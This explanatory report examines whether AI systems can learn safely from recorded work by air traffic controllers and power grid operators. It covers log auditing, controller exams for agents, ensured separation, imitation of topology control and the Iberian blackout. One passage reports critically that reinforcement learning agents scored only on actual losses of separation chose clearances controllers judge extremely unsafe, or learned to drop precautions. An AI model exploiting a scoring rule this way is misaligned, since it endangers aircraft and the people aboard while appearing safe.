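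Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, suggest using the demonstrator's carefulness as an extra clue. They built a game on a four-by-six grid, with a cliff along one edge and a goal at the end of the cliff. Moves sometimes go in a random direction. The player can make a move more reliable by holding a key down for longer, but loses points for doing so. At care level c, the move goes as intended with probability 1 − 2^(−c), and the penalty rises by the same amount with each level.

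A simplified calculation shows why this reveals severity. Suppose each level costs 1 point and one slip in four goes over the cliff. Moving up to level c reduces the chance of a slip by 2^(−c), so it is worth the cost only if

(loss from falling) × 2^(−c) / 4 ≥ 1

A sensible player who stops at level 5 must therefore think that a fall would lose them between 128 and 256 points, and one who stops at level 8 must think it would lose them between 1,024 and 2,048. The imitator can learn this without ever seeing the player fall. But this works only if being careful has a downside, because otherwise a player would always choose the maximum.

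One of the two researchers played the game 10 times, and the learner correctly inferred the penalty for falling off the cliff from those runs. A baseline that used 10,000 computer-generated runs without carefulness found the cliff but greatly underestimated the penalty.

This result is promising, but it comes from a simple game. The player was an author who knew the game well, and the inferred scores varied considerably. The baseline also used a different learning method, so carefulness may not explain the whole difference. Most importantly, the game measured care directly and attached a fixed penalty to it. In real work, an engineer would have to infer care from signs such as slower movements, which can also mean tiredness or inexperience. A rule that requires the same checks before every procedure would hide differences in care. Carefulness also reflects only what the demonstrator believes,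 so it can't reveal a danger that nobody has recognised.

### A checklist for auditing a log

1. Inputs. Does the log contain everything the person acted on, at the moment they acted? One way to check is to show competent colleagues the log up to a decision and ask what they would do. If they cannot tell, something is probably missing. Mark any input that could be a result of the action, like the brake light.

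2. Actions. Does the log contain the command, what the equipment then did, or both? *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that robot demonstrations differ in this respect, and that people adjust their commands to make up for imperfect machinery. An order to open a power line is not the same record as an open line.

3. Deliberate inaction. Can a reader distinguish a decision to wait from a moment when nobody was looking? If both appear as blanks, the imitator learns from inattention as well as judgement.

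4. Spoken exchanges. Does the log include warnings, requests and refusals, whether by radio, by telephone or across the room? A colleague's remark may be the reason for an action, and an instruction may be the action itself.

5. Timing. Do all the clocks agree, and did staff make entries at the time? Suppose an anaesthetist gives a drug that lowers blood pressure, and someone enters it three minutes late. The log shows the pressure falling and then the drug, so an imitator may learn to give the drug to patients whose pressure is already falling.

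6. Reasons. Did the person record why they acted, and did they do so before they knew the result? Reasons help an engineer draw the causal diagram, but an imitator that can state reasons doesn't necessarily act on them. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, trained driving models to explain what would have prevented an accident before choosing whether to stop, slow down or keep going. Hiding the object that caused the danger changed the models' decisions about as often as hiding an irrelevant object, whereas people changed their decisions only when the real cause was hidden.

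## What can be learned from air traffic controllers' recorded work?

An en route air traffic controller looks after aircraft between the climb away from one airport and the approach to the next. A control centre divides this airspace into blocks called sectors. London's centre has 32, which its staff combine into 5 to 15 groups depending on traffic, according to Pepper and colleagues. In each group, one tactical controller gives pilots instructions, called clearances, often with a planning controller alongside. The tactical controller must keep aircraft 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, and deliver each one to the next sector at a point and height agreed between the two sectors. The controller should do this with few instructions, because pilots share the radio frequency.

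A controller's choices are easy to write down. The digital twin of London's airspace accepts eleven kinds of clearance, such as "fly heading", "climb now" and "route direct to", which reflect those commonly used there. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) points out that headings usually come in steps of 5 degrees, giving 72 options, and that there are about twenty flight levels between 20,000 and 40,000 feet.

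### What the archive contains

The twin belongs to Project Bluebird, a research partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. Its archive covers 20 million flights. Radar and other sensors supply each aircraft's position, height, heading and speed, and NATS's traffic management system supplies timestamped flight plans, clearances and agreements between sectors. For some aircraft, the archive also includes the level the crew selected, so an engineer can compare it with the level the controller ordered.

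The twin also keeps both the weather forecast that controllers had and a later reconstruction of the actual wind. An imitator should learn from the forecast, because if it learned from the reconstruction, it would rely on information that no controller has at the time.

Speech is the main gap. Control centres record their radio and telephone lines, but Pepper and colleagues do not list voice among the twin's sources. A log of clearances does not show whether the pilot asked for a descent, accepted it reluctantly or had to hear it twice. It also omits remarks from the planning controller.

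*Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that let a controller try out a clearance and see the predicted conflicts before issuing it. Saving these trials would take little extra work and would give a centre a record of the options that the controller considered and rejected. Ordinary demonstrations don't include these rejected options, which are some of the best evidence of what the controller was trying to avoid.

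NATS's training college has a smaller but in some ways better collection. Trainees work through 31 practice exercises in a simulator, and Pepper and colleagues had logs of 32 runs of each, nearly a thousand in all. Dozens of people start each exercise from the same situation, which hardly ever happens in live traffic, so researchers can compare the logs to see which decisions everyone makes and which vary. The demonstrators are beginners, but an engineer could use the college's grades to pick out the runs worth copying. So far the researchers have used these logs to check that the twin moves aircraft the same way the college's simulator does.

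### Has anyone trained an imitator on clearances?

Bluebird's researchers have mostly used the archive for purposes other than imitating controllers. According to Karp and Iannotta, NATS made the records available for developing agents, which are programs that issue clearances, and for calibrating the twin. Silicon UK's *UK Researchers Develop Train AI To Aid Air-Traffic Controllers* reported less specifically that the project was using 10 million flight paths to train its AI system, which sounds like imitation. The model that Pepper and colleagues trained most directly on the archive learned how aircraft climb and descend. Another model estimates how much work each aircraft is about to cause the controller. Both models would help a system that imitates controllers, but neither chooses clearances. The project's five mature agents use methods ranging from hand-written rules to reinforcement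 learning.

Copying has been more common in research on controllers' individual styles. Two good controllers may solve the same conflict differently, one by turning an aircraft behind the other and one by stopping a climb early. In 2014 Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst reported an experiment in which professional controllers received advice on simulated conflicts. Some of the advice was a disguised replay of the controller's own earlier solution, and some was a colleague's contrasting one. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often, but still rejected some of them. MAHALO, a European project that ran from 2020 to 2022, trained models on individual controllers' recorded solutions. It then compared advice in a controller's own style with advice in the group's average style and advice from an optimising program.

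Differences in controllers' styles create a narrow safety problem for a model trained on their records. Suppose half the controllers in a log turn an aircraft 20 degrees left to avoid another, and half turn it 20 degrees right. A model that predicts the average heading will send it straight ahead. A model that assigns probabilities to the possible headings avoids this, but if it chooses again at every radar update, it can begin one controller's plan and finish with another's. Training on one person removes the mixture but leaves far fewer records. The model also copies that person's bad habits, and a controller who recognises her own style in its advice may be less likely to notice mistakes.

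Programs that learn without demonstrations need a scoring rule instead, and according to Kent and colleagues, it is extremely hard to write one for what controllers expect to see, such as tidy headings and standard flows of traffic. Agents trained by reinforcement learning also tend to issue streams of tiny corrections. *Online Action-Stacking* penalises frequent instructions during training, so that the agent gives them in short bursts, and then merges each burst into one clearance. For example, three left turns of 10 degrees become "turn left 30 degrees". This works, at least with one or two aircraft, but any hour of recorded controlling would already have shown controllers giving one clearance instead of several small ones.

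### Two programs take the trainees' exam

The most informative test of Bluebird's agents is one that NATS designed for people. Carvell and colleagues adapted the basic course for trainee controllers, whose content follows from legal requirements, into Machine Basic Training. They began with the 39 objectives that NATS tests through practical exercises and held fifteen workshops with working controllers and instructors to decide which ones a program should attempt. They kept safety, controlling and planning. They also kept part of coordination, which involves making and keeping agreements between sectors, but fixed the agreements in advance. They left out "human factors", such as resilience after a mistake, and radio communication, so the programs send clearances through software instead of speaking to pilots.

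The programs could practise on the course's exercises as often as their developers liked, but the exam exercises stayed hidden. An exam has three half-hour simulations. An instructor watches each one, grades every area on a four-point scale and writes a report with reasons. A separate assessor then reads all three reports and marks each area satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in every area to pass.

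Two agents took the exam, and neither learned by imitating controllers. Programmers wrote Hawk's rules from interviews with experts, discussions with instructors and training material. Hawk therefore reflects what controllers say about their work, which may differ from what they do. Falcon is an optimiser. It represents each aircraft's path as a series of points and levels, varies them at random, keeps the variations that do better on safety, exit conditions and efficiency, and repeats the process.

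| Satisfactory in: | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the January runs, Hawk scored higher than Falcon for controlling because its manoeuvres came from experts and looked familiar to the instructors. Falcon scored perfectly for coordination because its developers had made the agreed exit conditions a fixed requirement of the optimisation. Richard Cannon of NATS explains in CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI* that the team had to limit how far ahead one agent planned so that it could keep up with an exam in real time, which weakened its long-term planning.

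Hawk improved by August because its developers acted on the written reports. The first assessor noted three aircraft that had missed their exit levels, one by enough to involve two other sectors. The developers changed the rules, and in the second exam every aircraft reached its level. They also made Hawk search for conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position in advance, and the planning grade rose. The programmers did the job of a learning algorithm by turning an expert's criticism into new rules, with two exams in seven months.

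### How far do instructors agree?

These grades are useful only if other instructors would give similar ones. To test this, Carvell and colleagues replayed recordings of human trainees and of the agents in the same simulator. At least seven instructors independently scored each of the 19 scenarios, which lasted about half an hour.

The researchers report two main measures. Spearman's rho compares the rankings of two instructors, with 1 for identical order and 0 for no relation, and its average over the pairs was 0.59. Kendall's W measures the agreement of the whole group on a scale from 0 to 1, and it was 0.64. These are almost the same finding. For m instructors who rank everything without ties,

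average rho = (m × W − 1) / (m − 1)

which gives 0.58 for seven instructors and a W of 0.64. When the researchers shuffled the scores at random many times, agreement came out clearly lower than the real figures. Instructors were about as consistent on programs as on people.

That is respectable agreement for a judgement of skill, but one instructor's score is still noisy. If 0.59 is taken as the reliability of a single score, the standard formula gives a reliability of about 0.81 for the average of three instructors' scores and about 0.91 for the average of seven. Training a system on such scores would therefore require several experts to score each half-hour of traffic. Agreement also doesn't prove that the instructors are right, since they all teach the same course, though the course has a clear reason for its strictest demand.

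### Separation that nobody had ensured

No two aircraft came too close in any of Falcon's exercises, but the assessor wrote that safety "was not ensured" in several situations. The comments on Hawk were similar. It had maintained separation throughout, but it had given one unsafe clearance and failed six times to ensure separation.

Suppose one aircraft is cruising at 30,000 feet and another, flying towards it at 26,000 feet, asks to climb to 34,000. The controller expects the climbing aircraft to be well above the other by the time they meet, so she could clear it straight to 34,000 feet and keep watch. If it climbs as expected, no conflict arises. But if it is heavier than she thought, it may be passing through 30,000 feet as the other arrives, and she will have to turn one of them. If both are flying at 450 knots, the distance between them shrinks by 15 nautical miles every minute, so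 they close the last 5 miles in 20 seconds, or about three radar updates. A blocked radio or a slow reply would use up that time.

NATS teaches controllers to clear the climbing aircraft to 29,000 feet first, and to let it go higher once the two have passed. That way, the aircraft will stay apart even if the controller loses radio contact. On most days both methods end the same way, with separation maintained and the climbing aircraft at 34,000 feet.

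To state the difference exactly, let s be the situation just after a clearance and w be everything uncertain about what follows, such as wind, climb rate and the pilot's delay.

- Separation is maintained if the aircraft stayed far enough apart in the one future that happened.
- Separation is ensured if, starting from s, with no further clearances, they would stay far enough apart for every plausible w.

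A radar track is enough to answer the first question. The second is about what could have happened but didn't, so answering it requires either a simulation or someone who can imagine those outcomes, as the instructors did while watching.

They also got far more information from a short exam than a count of accidents could have given, because six failures to ensure separation are visible in a single afternoon. If losses of separation happen at random at a constant rate of λ an hour, the chance of seeing none in an hour and a half is e^(−1.5λ), which is still 5% when λ is 2. So a clean exam is compatible with two losses of separation an hour, a catastrophic rate for a real sector. Ruling out a rate of one loss in 10,000 hours with the same confidence would take about 30,000 clean hours.

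Earlier research on automated control often missed this. *Online Action-Stacking* criticises a well-designed reinforcement learning system for penalising only actual losses of separation, which left it free to choose actions that real controllers would judge extremely unsafe. In the paper's own scenarios, the agent must keep aircraft 5 miles apart even if it gives no further instructions.

Kent and colleagues build the idea into the program. Their agent, Mallard, is also rules-based, and it works in airspace where aircraft follow fixed parallel lanes. Before giving any clearance, it simulates the whole plan with different winds, slow pilots and a 15-minute loss of communication in which every aircraft keeps following its last instruction. At 450 knots, an aircraft covers about 112 nautical miles in that time, most of the way across a typical sector. If any pair comes too close, Mallard looks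 for another plan. So far it has resolved conflicts only in simplified tests, and its simulations don't cover every plausible future. But it does show that engineers can turn "ensuring separation" into a check a computer can run on each clearance.

### Would an imitator learn the safe method?

Behaviour cloning might preserve controllers' precautions, and this is the best argument for learning from their logs. Clearing the aircraft to 29,000 feet first is an action, so it appears in the record, and behaviour cloning would copy it without representing its purpose. A system that learned from the results of the same flights could learn to drop the extra step, because it uses fuel, requires a radio call and almost never changes the outcome.

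However, an imitator can fail to learn the step with little effect on its measured error. If one clearance in twenty is a precaution of this kind, an imitator that leaves out every precaution and copies everything else still matches the controller 95% of the time and keeps aircraft apart in nearly every test.

The remedy is to test agreement and safety separately. Engineers can measure how often the imitator agrees with the controller, and simulate what would happen after each of its clearances if it gave no further instructions. The twin already calculates indicators of assured safety as well as counting losses of separation. It would be worth running the same check on the archive before training on it. Licensed controllers may take shortcuts that the college forbids, perhaps with good reason, because they know the local traffic and are watching it. But a clearance that is safe because an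 experienced person will follow it up is a poor demonstration for a system that may not do so. If many recorded clearances fail the check, engineers will have to remove them or give them less weight, and ask controllers which of the failures were deliberate.

Whether a controller assigns 29,000 feet as a precaution or merely because it is convenient depends on the other aircraft, which the archive includes. The recorded inputs therefore contain most of the reasons for separation decisions, so these decisions are better suited to imitation than those that depend on a pilot's tone of voice.

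### Trials beside live traffic

Bluebird planned to move from exam exercises to real flights in 2026 through a shadow trial, in which a program receives the same live information as the controllers but puts no flights at risk because it has no connection to the pilots. According to Karp and Iannotta, data leaves the operations room at Swanwick through a one-way link, the agent gives instructions to simulated copies of the aircraft, and the researchers compare its work with that of the controllers on duty. In an earlier trial with historical traffic, an agent controlled a London sector between 20,000 and 30,000 feet while human controllers handled the sector above and commented on its performance. The Turing Institute called the results "promising".

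It is unclear whether the live trial has taken place. In March 2026, NATS announced that the project had won two engineering awards. NATS's *AAWG members stood together* (2026), published in June, describes a demonstration of Bluebird to European visitors at its research laboratory. Neither source mentions a shadow trial or any result from one.

A shadow trial is safe because nobody acts on the agent's decisions, but that also limits what it can measure. Once the agent turns an aircraft that the real controller left alone, the simulated and real aircraft are in different places, and the controller's later clearances no longer respond to the situation the agent faces. A direct comparison is therefore fair only up to the first disagreement. To judge what the agent does after that, somebody has to watch the simulation and say what they would have done, as in interactive imitation, or run the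 check for ensured separation.

Another difficulty is that the twin replays the real movements of aircraft outside the agent's sector. If the agent hands over an aircraft late or at the wrong height, no neighbouring controller objects or rearranges traffic. Human controllers can manage the neighbouring sectors instead, which is more realistic but takes up their time.

Pepper and colleagues think that agents are close to human performance in routine scenarios, but they call certified use in operations a significant long-term challenge. The US Federal Aviation Administration has begun an $875 million push to make its airspace more efficient with the help of AI, though critics say it won't solve bigger problems with air traffic control (Rose, 2026, *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*).

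### Routine conflicts and emergencies

Resolving ordinary conflicts is close to an ideal task for learning from demonstrations, because trained people do it all day and the archive holds many examples. Emergencies are harder to learn this way, partly because they are rare. If one kind of emergency, such as a sudden loss of cabin pressure in busy airspace, happened once in a million flights, the whole archive would contain about twenty examples, spread over different sectors, traffic levels and controllers. That is fewer than the 32 runs the college has of a single beginners' exercise. Much of the response would also be spoken, including the pilot's first call, the questions that follow and the telephone calls to other sectors. The twin is little help yet because its developers still have to set up airspace incursions, radio failures and decompressions by hand. Reports of close approaches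 add some cases, but people write them only after something has gone wrong.

Failures of the control system itself are harder still to learn from. *NATS report reveals one-millisecond software defect behind September air traffic chaos* (Harding, 2026) describes one such failure. Another fault that month hit the centre at Prestwick and led to at least 227 cancellations, according to *UK Air Traffic Control Hit by Second Fault in Two Weeks* (IBTimes UK, 2026). An imitator can learn little from a handful of such days, because the next fault will probably be a new one. Much of the response, such as delaying and cancelling flights, is also outside the tactical controller's job, and a fault may disable the recording equipment.

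Routine records do show one part of emergency work, the preparation. Every few minutes, a controller ensures separation by putting aircraft on paths that will keep them apart for a while even if the radio fails, and the records contain millions of examples of this. An AI that learned to do this reliably would still not know how to handle a radio failure. But if the AI stopped working or met something it had never seen, the aircraft in its sector would already be on such paths, and a person would have time to take over.

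## What can be learned from power grid operators' recorded work?

A power line heats up as it carries current. Its thermal limit is the current it can carry for long periods without overheating, and engineers describe how hard it is working by its loading:

loading = current in the line / thermal limit

Above a loading of 1, the metal expands and the line sags towards whatever is beneath it. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) gives trees, roads and passers-by as examples. Automatic relays therefore disconnect the line, and its current immediately moves to other lines. If that overloads another line, relays disconnect it too, which leaves even more current for the rest. Engineers call this a cascading failure, and it can black out a whole country.

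Operators guard against cascades with a rule called N-1 security, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any one element, such as a line, a transformer or a power station. For line loading, this means that

for every element k, the highest loading on any line after losing k is below 1

Suppose three identical lines run side by side from a power station to a city. If each carries 60% of its limit and one fails, the other two rise to 90% and the city keeps its power. If each carries 70%, losing one would push the other two to 105%, so the operator has to act beforehand, even though every line is comfortably within its limit. N-1 security, like ensured separation in air traffic control, depends on what could happen next, and standard software already checks it for grid operators.

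Operators mostly have to find their own solutions to the problems the software detects. According to Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, operators think of possible actions, try them in a simulator and rely heavily on experience. They also have to choose each action early enough for it to work before the deadline. If a line will disconnect in 20 minutes and a power station needs 15 minutes to change its output, the operator has 5 minutes to choose that option.

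### Five kinds of work

Voltage control keeps the voltage within a set range across the network. ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal* lists the actions that operators take by hand: connecting or disconnecting lines and voltage-control devices, and changing transformer settings. A log can capture these discrete actions exactly. But generators and some other equipment also adjust voltage automatically, so the operator's actions are hard to interpret without a record of what those machines were doing.

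Redispatch relieves an overloaded line by paying power stations to produce more or less than they had planned. Because the stations are paid, each order should leave a record with a time and an amount. Imitating operators is less useful here because engineers already have good optimisation methods for choosing the cheapest safe redispatch.

Planned switching takes equipment out of service for maintenance or testing. Operators do it often and on a schedule, so an engineer with the schedule can tell why each line was taken out. The harder decision is whether the rest of the grid can operate without the line that day, and the log captures that judgement only if it includes the requests operators refused or postponed as well as those they approved.

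Operators can also steer current away from a busy line by changing the grid's topology, the pattern of connections between its parts. A typical substation has two busbars, conductors that lines and generators attach to, and moving a line from one to the other changes the routes current can take. Han, Xu and Hill (2026), in *Power Grid Topology Control*, point out that this costs little because the circuit breakers are already there and can often switch tens of thousands of times. Operators make many such changes, but the logs rarely record the reasons.

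Restoration after a blackout leaves the fewest records because it is rare. In most countries, nobody on shift has ever restarted the whole grid.

### What the French archive contains

RTE, which runs the French transmission grid, once planned to train a model to imitate its operators' decisions. *Introducing machine learning for power system operation support* (Donnot, Guyon and colleagues, 2017) describes an archive that saves the state of the grid every five minutes. The study used about 485,000 of these snapshots, from November 2011 to August 2016. Each covers more than 11,000 lines and includes the output of every power station, the demand at every point, the voltages and the topology.

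There were good reasons to copy operators. An operator may avoid a certain breaker because it is in poor condition, even though no database records its condition. An imitator would learn to avoid it too, without anyone having to write a rule. Operators might also trust suggestions that resemble what they already do. But the imitator would keep avoiding the breaker after someone had repaired it, because the snapshots don't include the reason for avoiding it.

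The missing reasons were the main obstacle. If a breaker opened between two snapshots, the archive did not show whether an operator was protecting an overloaded line or a technician was checking that the breaker still worked. Donnot and colleagues therefore tried to infer which changes had protected the grid, in two steps:

1. Take the topology at one time and combine it with the supply and demand at a later time, up to 24 hours ahead. Simulate the result. If a line overloads, the operators must have changed something in between that prevented it.
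2. List the topology changes that really took place in that interval, and find the smallest set that removes the overload.

They ran this on the first six months of 2012. Of about 1.16 million simulated grids, 81,476 had an overload, and for 17,587 of those a change at a single substation was enough to fix it. After removing duplicates, they had 3,266 different protective actions.

This method is clever, but the actions it infers are weaker evidence than demonstrations. It would count a maintenance job as a protective action if the job happened to relieve a line. The simulations also used the demand that occurred, whereas the operator had only a forecast. For almost four in five of the overloaded grids, no single recorded change was enough to fix the overload. Some of those grids may be unrealistic, because the method can combine a quiet night's topology with the next day's peak demand.

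The method also missed precautions against failures that didn't happen. Checking N-1 security for every simulated grid would have taken about 10,000 times as much computing, so the researchers only checked whether each line stayed below 95% of its limit with everything else working. Suppose an operator rearranges a substation because the loss of one line would overload another, but no line fails that day. Nothing would have overloaded without the change, so the method would not detect the change. An imitator trained on the results would learn how operators prevent overloads but not how they maintain N-1 security, which is the more important part of the job.

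Donnot and colleagues left training the imitator as the next step, but no published study appears to have trained one on the recorded decisions of human grid operators. *Design and implementation of an environment for Learning to Run* (2021), which describes a simulator of the French type of grid, reported that its developers had no labelled data on what operators did in given crises. It added that operators often act in anticipation of trouble, so an imitator would need the forecasts as well. The developers chose reinforcement learning instead, because a simulator can generate as much experience as a learner needs.

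### When the demonstrator is a program

Researchers have trained models to imitate search programs, which find good actions by simulating many possibilities. People are poor demonstrators of topology control because they have far too many topologies to explore. A substation with eight connections and two busbars has 2⁷ = 128 arrangements, and ten such substations have about 10²¹ combined arrangements, though many of these would be unusable.

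De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2024) tested this approach in *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions*, using a small standard grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. The demonstrators were two programs that did nothing until a line reached 97% of its limit. The greedy program then simulated every allowed action and chose the one that gave the lowest maximum loading. The N-1 program also simulated each action with various lines out of service, and chose the action with the lowest loading in the worst of those cases.

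The imitator was a neural network trained on almost 200,000 of these decisions. The researchers tested it alone and with two kinds of help. In the first, a simulator checked each action, and the system did nothing if the action would worsen an overload. In the second, one of the demonstrators also took over whenever a line reached its limit. A day counted as completed if the grid kept supplying its customers until midnight. In the tests with unplanned outages, a program disconnected a random line for four hours, twice a day.

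| | Days completed, no outages | Days completed, unplanned outages | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No actions | 59.8% | 46.6% | none |
| Greedy program | 99.7% | 81.8% | 0.68 s |
| N-1 program | 100% | 92.4% | 4.7 s |
| Imitator alone | 96.3% | 86.3% | 0.0006 s |
| Imitator with simulator check | 98.95% | 89.6% | 0.011 s |
| Same, with greedy program as fallback | 99.85% | 93.8% | 0.033 s |
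| Same, with N-1 program as fallback | 99.97% | 95.2% | 0.093 s |

The imitator alone was about 8,000 times as fast as the N-1 program, but it would black out this grid about once every 27 days. With the check and the N-1 fallback, it would cause a blackout about once in nine years and still be 50 times as fast as the N-1 program. With unplanned outages, even this best version failed about one day in 21. Two long outages a day is a harsh test, but the random outages affected only six lines, and the training data included days with each of those six out of service. The researchers had excluded from these outages most of the lines whose loss the greedy program could not handle. They also left those lines out of the N-1 program's calculations, so it did not ensure full N-1 security.

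On new data, the imitator chose the same action as its demonstrators only 76% of the time. De Jong and colleagues suspect this was partly because the imitator did not receive a forecast of the next five minutes that the demonstrators used in their simulations. Information was missing here, as with the horn that the camera missed, even though the engineers had designed both the demonstrators and the recording.

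The imitator with a fallback did better than either demonstrator when there were unplanned outages. The researchers suggest, but have not tested, that this is because the imitator rarely chose unusual actions, and common actions are common because they work in many situations. If they are right, this bias toward common actions helped on a small grid with familiar outages, but it could be harmful in an emergency that requires an unusual action.

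Programs are convenient demonstrators. They can answer many questions from the learner, which makes interactive imitation practical, and de Jong and colleagues suggest it as a next step. Engineers can also measure a program's competence before copying it. However, a program's decisions reflect only what is in its simulator. The two demonstrators in this experiment chose actions based only on line loading, so an imitator could not learn from them to avoid a worn breaker. Copying a search program makes its decisions faster, but it doesn't capture the unwritten knowledge that made RTE want to copy people.

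### Larger grids and newer models

In most of the more recent work, a learned model still proposes actions and a simulator checks them. Chehade and Zhu (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, trained a language model for days when a utility has to switch off lines so that they don't start wildfires. The model is given a description of the lines that are off and chooses up to three more to disconnect to relieve the rest. It learned from an optimiser's decisions on a standard grid with 118 connection points, using a set of just 200 scenarios for both training and testing.

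Before training, the model's choices left the grid with no workable solution in half of the scenarios. Training reduced this to less than a tenth, although a small conventional neural network trained on the same decisions failed even less often. The optimiser it imitated used a simplified model of electricity that ignores voltage, so the trained model would have ignored voltage too. Chehade and Zhu corrected this with a second round of training, using a fuller simulation to rank pairs of the model's own plans by how close they kept voltages to normal.

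The closest thing to a comparison with human operators is *Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), which uses data from TenneT, the Dutch grid operator. El Manyari, Fuxjäger and colleagues used reinforcement learning to plan the next day's topology for a real network with 1,338 lines. They counted a day as solved if at least one plan kept the grid N-1 secure in every hour. Their methods solved all 31 test days from the same period as the training data and more than three quarters of 181 later days. Each set of plans took four to seven minutes to produce.

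The experiment compared the learned plans with strategies that operators use, such as rearranging one particular substation or disconnecting one particular line. The learned plans solved more days, but the experiment kept each operator strategy fixed all day, while a person would have changed it when it stopped working. It therefore shows that the planner is better than the operators' standard strategies, but not whether it is better than the operators themselves. The weaker results on later days also suggest that learning from old logs is risky, because supply and demand patterns on a grid keep changing.

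Other researchers have stopped trying to copy complete decisions. *Machine learning-guided real-time AC optimal transmission switching* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that estimates how much money disconnecting each line would save. An exact solver then checks the most promising options. In a simulated Texas grid with 2,000 connection points and many new data centres, disconnecting five lines cut generation costs by 32%, and the search took less than 50 seconds. The solver checks only the grid's steady state, so the researchers limit how many lines the program may disconnect, in case a very different network is unstable.

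*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* describes TenneT's GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. The tool gives operators several actions to choose from, with the evidence for and against each, instead of recommending one to accept or reject. An option that is best for one of TenneT's aims is often worse for another. These aims include low loading after the loss of a line, few switching operations and a topology close to the normal one.

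A tool like this could also produce the demonstrations that grid operators' logs lack. Each use could record the situation, the options, the predicted effects of each option and the operator's choice, so an engineer would no longer have to infer from snapshots what the operator was trying to do. But the records would show only how operators choose from a program's list. If the program never offers the right action, operators can't demonstrate it, and a busy operator may take the first option that looks acceptable.

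### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The official investigation, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), calls it the most severe blackout in Europe for more than 20 years and the first ever caused by excessive voltage. ENTSO-E is the association of European transmission operators. Its panel of 49 experts reconstructed what the control rooms did before the blackout, so we can ask whether the operators' actions would be good demonstrations for an AI.

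Shortly before the collapse, power swung back and forth across the network in two oscillations. The second lasted from 12:19 to 12:22, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. To calm both oscillations, operators reduced exports from Spain to France, connected lines in the south of Spain and changed the operating mode of a direct-current link between the two countries. These measures followed a protocol the French and Spanish operators had agreed on. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish operator, says that changing the link's mode had worked very well over the years, and it worked again that day.

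However, the same measures left many lines carrying less power, and a lightly loaded line tends to raise the voltage around it. The operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that lower the voltage, because voltage had dipped during the oscillations. They now needed those reactors back, but staff had to connect each one by hand. By 12:32, about 58% of the country's reactor capacity was in use.

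The rest happened too fast for people to intervene. At 12:32:57, power stations in Granada producing 355 megawatts disconnected, which raised the voltage further. Stations in Badajoz disconnected at 12:33:16 and others across the south and west a second later, bringing the total loss to about 2,000 megawatts. By 12:33:21, Spain had lost its alternating-current connections to France and Morocco. Automatic systems cut off customers to save the grid, but this defence is designed for power shortages. It could not stop the voltage from rising, and cutting off customers leaves the lines even more lightly loaded.

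An imitator trained on years of similar episodes would probably have done what the operators did to stop the oscillations. Judged only by the log, those actions would have been correct, because the oscillations stopped and the voltage stayed within the permitted range. But Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, and that limit was close to the voltage at which power stations began to disconnect themselves.

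It isn't obvious how to handle such a day in a training set. De Jong and colleagues discarded every day on which their demonstrators failed, but doing so here would remove the only episode in which the protocol's side effect mattered. If the day were kept as an ordinary demonstration, the imitator would learn to repeat what the operators did. Marking all their actions as mistakes would teach it to let oscillations grow. Someone would have to review each action and say what the operators should have done instead.

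The log also omits much of what determined the outcome. According to pv magazine, operators had no live display of the gap between the voltage support the system needed and what generators were supplying. Power Magazine reported that several large conventional power stations met their voltage-support targets less than 75% of the time. Red Eléctrica (2025) says its plan for the day assumed, as usual, that all of them would comply with the rules. Engineers could now add the missing measurements to the record, but it still wouldn't show how operators respond to them, because the operators didn't have them at the time.

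Other people had made some of the most important decisions earlier. EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry, reports that a generator became unavailable the night before and nobody replaced it. That left fewer power stations scheduled to control voltage than on any other day in 2025. According to EPRG (2026), a presentation from an energy policy group at Cambridge, only ten conventional plants were providing fast voltage support, and few of them were in the south. A recording that began with the first oscillation would leave out the decision not to replace the generator.

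The reactor connections are probably the best demonstrations of the day. They were the right response, and ENTSO-E found that they helped to steady the voltage until 12:32. But behaviour cloning would copy the delays too, because the record shows when staff completed each connection. An engineer would have to shift each action back to when the operator decided on it, if anyone recorded that time. A simpler solution is to connect reactors automatically when voltage rises, and Enlit reports that the panel wants Europe's operators to consider a common approach to this.

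The blackout also exposes a weakness in the research on topology control. The programs that de Jong and colleagues copied act only when a line is close to its thermal limit, but the danger in Spain came partly from lines that were carrying too little power. Such programs can fail to act when high voltage is pushing a grid toward collapse. Checking an imitator's actions in a simulator makes it safer only against the dangers that the simulator includes. El Manyari and colleagues use a simplified model that leaves out voltage, and a solver that checks only the steady state cannot detect oscillations.

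Operators' old logs will become less useful as Spain changes its grid in response to the 2025 blackout. Red Eléctrica has begun to authorise wind and solar plants to control voltage, so an action that was right in 2025 may no longer be right in the same situation.

Restarting the grid produced a much rarer kind of record. Operators began with power stations that can start without outside help, used them to build small working areas called black-start islands, and then joined the islands together. Some of the first attempts failed and certain lines disconnected repeatedly, according to Power Peak Digest. Eight islands were running in Spain by 15:30, and the operators finished restoring Portugal at 00:22 and Spain at 04:00. Operators can rehearse parts of this work in training simulators, but Spain's regulator has warned that nobody has ever fully tested the restoration process (González, 2026,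 *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). A machine being taught to restart the Spanish grid would therefore have one complete run to learn from. The failed attempts may be the most valuable part of that run, since they show how operators recovered when a restart went wrong.

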